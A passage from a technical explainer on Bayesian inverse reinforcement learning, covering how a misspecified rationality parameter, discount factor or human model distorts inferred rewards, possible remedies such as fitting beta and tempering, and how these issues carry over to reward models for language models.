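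The experiment didn't include a MAP policy. QVIRL and AVRIL couldn't have provided a separate one, because a Gaussian's mode equals its mean. Comparing the two criteria would require ValueWalk's samples or another method that preserves the posterior's shape.

QVIRL's small example shows that the choice of planning criterion can matter even when the posterior is good. A shortcut led through the only cell whose reward was unknown, and the single demonstration gave no clear evidence about that cell. Planning with the mean gave the shortcut a Q-value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations from the mean, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7, so the robot went around.

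A posterior that is too narrow also makes it harder to choose useful queries. When the methods selected where to request demonstrations, AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 queries, while QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk.

### Against a single estimate on Atari

On two Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns a single Q-function and no posterior. Both methods learned from 20 demonstrations given as raw pixels.

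| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| Copying actions | 19.1 | 597 |

IQ-Learn scored slightly higher in both games, but the differences are within the noise. Keeping a posterior brought no visible benefit for matching the demonstrator's level of play, but it did help with prediction. The average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions in new games of Pong was −2.1 for QVIRL and −12.4 for IQ-Learn. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because QVIRL's probabilities average over uncertainty while IQ-Learn's treat one set of Q-values as certain. The Atari tests didn't include a cautious policy, which is where a posterior should be most useful.

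### When beta is too large

Even perfect samples from the posterior can mislead if the demonstrator makes more mistakes than the likelihood allows for. Suppose a robot can cross a lawn or take a detour that costs 1.5. The penalty for crossing is 0.5, 2.5 or 5.5, with prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The true penalty is 2.5, so the detour is better. But the demonstrator's beta is only 0.5, so they cross the lawn 38% of the time. The robot sees them cross once.

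| | Assumed beta 0.5 | Assumed beta 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the penalty is 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.991 |
| Probability that it is 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.009 |
| Probability that it is 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.000000002 |
| Most probable penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean penalty | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Average over worst 10% | 5.4 | 0.7 |

With the correct beta, a robot that uses the MAP reward crosses the lawn, but one that uses the mean or CVaR takes the detour. With an assumed beta of 5, all three cross. The mean favours crossing once the assumed beta exceeds about 0.7. At a beta of 5, a robot that uses CVaR over the worst 10% still crosses because the posterior gives the harmful possibilities less than 1% probability in total. It would take the detour only if it considered just the worst 1.8% or less.

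In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) state that whenever a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta increases. In their simulations, overestimating beta did much more harm than underestimating it.

More observations correct some of this error but not all of it. Suppose any penalty is possible, the prior is nearly flat, and the demonstrator takes the detour 62 times out of 100. With beta at 0.5, the estimated penalty is 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. With beta at 5, it is 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the true penalty is 22 standard deviations from the estimate. Under both estimates, the detour is better than crossing. But if the only available detour costs 2, the robot with the wrong beta of 5 crosses the lawn, whether it uses the mode,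 the mean or the worst 5% of the posterior.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a wrong beta only rescales the learned reward, assuming infinite data and a wholly unknown reward. If the cost of time were unknown in this example, a tenfold error in beta would shrink the costs of both detours and the penalty for crossing by the same factor, and the robot would choose correctly. The theorem does not cover this example because the designer had fixed the cost of time in advance, so the error shrank only part of the reward. A prior with a fixed scale can have a similar effect when data are scarce.

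### Small errors that cause large ones

Other mistakes in the model do more than rescale the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards after standardising them to remove potential shaping and differences of scale. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 is the maximum. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. At that distance, the two standardised rewards are 60 degrees apart.

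Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. If the observer assumes γ = 0.99, adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change the predicted behaviour. If the true discount factor is 0.98, the same addition amounts to shaping plus an extra reward of 0.01Φ(s′). A state with a potential of 1,000 then gives the robot a bonus of 10 each time it enters.

A prior can make such large potentials improbable, but the theorem covers every possible reward, however improbable. Skalse and Abate mention that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward remains in the set. The size of a Bayesian's error then depends on the prior even more than it would with a correct model.

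Skalse and Abate also prove that for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a completely different reward. With beta at 1, the demonstrator chooses the first of two actions 50.25% of the time if its Q-value is 0.01 higher than the second's, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower, so opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour. A posterior is more useful here than a single estimate, because after 1,000 choices it would still give both preferences substantial probability, while the maximum-likelihood reward would reflect only one.

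Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they begin with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but for whom the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward is badly wrong. They do this by changing the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In one example, they multiply the density near a single recorded action by a billion for a small range of rewards. That action is then overwhelming evidence for those rewards, but an observer using the standard model can't know this, and a posterior computed from the same wrong likelihood would not reflect it either.

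Real people are unlikely to have biases at exactly the actions that happen to be on record. Hong and colleagues therefore add two assumptions, that the data identify a unique reward and that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward's parameters. The expected squared error of the estimate is then at most

(2/c) × KL(demonstrator's policy, assumed policy)

where c measures the strength of the concavity. A better model of the demonstrator therefore lowers the limit on the error. They also bound the KL divergence for particular biases, but these bounds can be loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 9.1. Assuming that the demonstrator acts at random would give a divergence of at most 1.6.

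Hong and colleagues found that the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as their assumed model of the person improved. They tested this on simulated people who underestimate randomness or care too little about the future, and on demonstrations from 10 people playing a game of landing a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then mixed its policy into the assumed model in increasing proportions. The inferred reward became more accurate as the proportion increased.

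These experiments had only one unknown number, either the reward at a goal or the position of a landing pad, so they could not include the shaped rewards that Skalse and Abate's theorem relies on. Skalse and Abate also object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, and that rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore most relevant to a reward with a few well-chosen features, and Skalse and Abate's to a flexible reward such as a neural network.

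### Possible remedies

One way to estimate beta is to give people a known reward and watch how well they pursue it. Ghosal and colleagues did this with four known rewards and five responses for each. With simulated people who followed the softmax model, the fitted beta worked almost as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 when the people made many mistakes. They measured the policy loss from planning with the posterior mean, so the fitted beta improved the resulting policy and not only the fit to the demonstrations. Fitting beta also helped when people had systematic biases that the softmax doesn't describe. The method assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as carefully as their own, which may not be true.

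Ordinary demonstrations can't separate beta from the scale of the reward without help from a prior, as in Choi and Kim's joint search.

Ghosal and colleagues advise choosing a low beta when in doubt. They support this with a theorem that, if the person is optimal, the true reward maximises the likelihood for any beta. However, the proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, and doubling the true reward would usually give a higher likelihood. QVIRL's tests partly support the advice. With few demonstrations, it predicted the best actions most accurately when it assumed a beta below the true one. But a low beta also keeps the posterior close to the prior, which can make the posterior mean a worse estimate, as happened with Choi and Kim's optimal demonstrators.

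Statisticians have a more general remedy called tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power t between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior (*Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers*, 2019). With t = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with t = 0 the data have no effect. The SafeBayesian method chooses t by how well the resulting posterior predicts data. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lists several other ways to choose t.

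Tempering reduces overconfidence but can't move the peak of the likelihood, whereas a correct beta would have fixed both problems. In the lawn example with 100 choices and a beta of 5, the likelihood is e¹²⁴ times higher at its peak of 1.6 than at the true penalty of 2.5. With t = 0.01, it is only 3.5 times higher. A cautious robot would now allow for a penalty of 2.5, but the MAP estimate under a flat prior would still be 1.6. Tempering therefore helps only criteria that use the width of the posterior.

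A better model of behaviour can help more. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming softmax choices when people were short-sighted led to very poor inferences. Assuming the right kind of bias often worked much better, even when its assumed strength was wrong.

Learning the bias from the same demonstrations brings back ambiguity, as Wei and colleagues note for a demonstrator's rewards and beliefs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate a person's reward from their way of choosing, so some knowledge about how people err has to come from outside the demonstrations.

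### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models commonly learn a reward from preferences rather than demonstrations. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a neural network learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The likelihood is a softmax over two options, as in Bayesian REX, so it avoids the planning problem that AVRIL, ValueWalk and QVIRL work around. But approximating a posterior over the weights of a large network is still difficult, and a single maximum-likelihood reward model is much simpler to train.

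Beta causes the same trouble here. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual formula sets it to 1, and that estimating it separately requires a known reward for calibration. Another option is to assume that people choose at random some fixed fraction of the time. Suppose one response has a reward 10 higher than the other's. With beta at 1, the softmax gives a mistaken preference a probability of 0.005%. If people choose at random in 10% of comparisons, the probability is about 5%, or 1,100 times higher. An accidental choice of the worse response is then much weaker evidence that it is better.

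Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons carried more information about the reward than demonstrations when people made many mistakes, and less when people chose carefully. This was true even when beta was the same for comparisons and demonstrations.

An ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, can substitute for a posterior and takes less computation. The networks' average score serves as the posterior mean, and their lowest score serves as the worst case. But networks trained on the same comparisons with the same likelihood can share the same error. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, every network may learn to reward confidence, and their agreement would look like certainty. QVIRL's experiments give some evidence that a fitted posterior can do better than an ensemble, although they used demonstrations rather than comparisons.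 In a landing task and a driving task, QVIRL matched the demonstrator's performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods tested, which included an ensemble of IQ-Learn models.

Taking the lowest score requires the networks' scores to have a common reference point, just as maxmin and CVaR require one for returns. Adding a constant to all of one network's scores doesn't change the preferences it predicts, but it can change which response a cautious system chooses.

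Checking calibration is harder for language models than it was on the grids, because nobody knows the true reward. New comparisons can test whether preferences the model predicts with 90% probability are right 90% of the time, but they can't test the parts of the reward that comparisons don't determine, or reveal an error that the people making the comparisons share.
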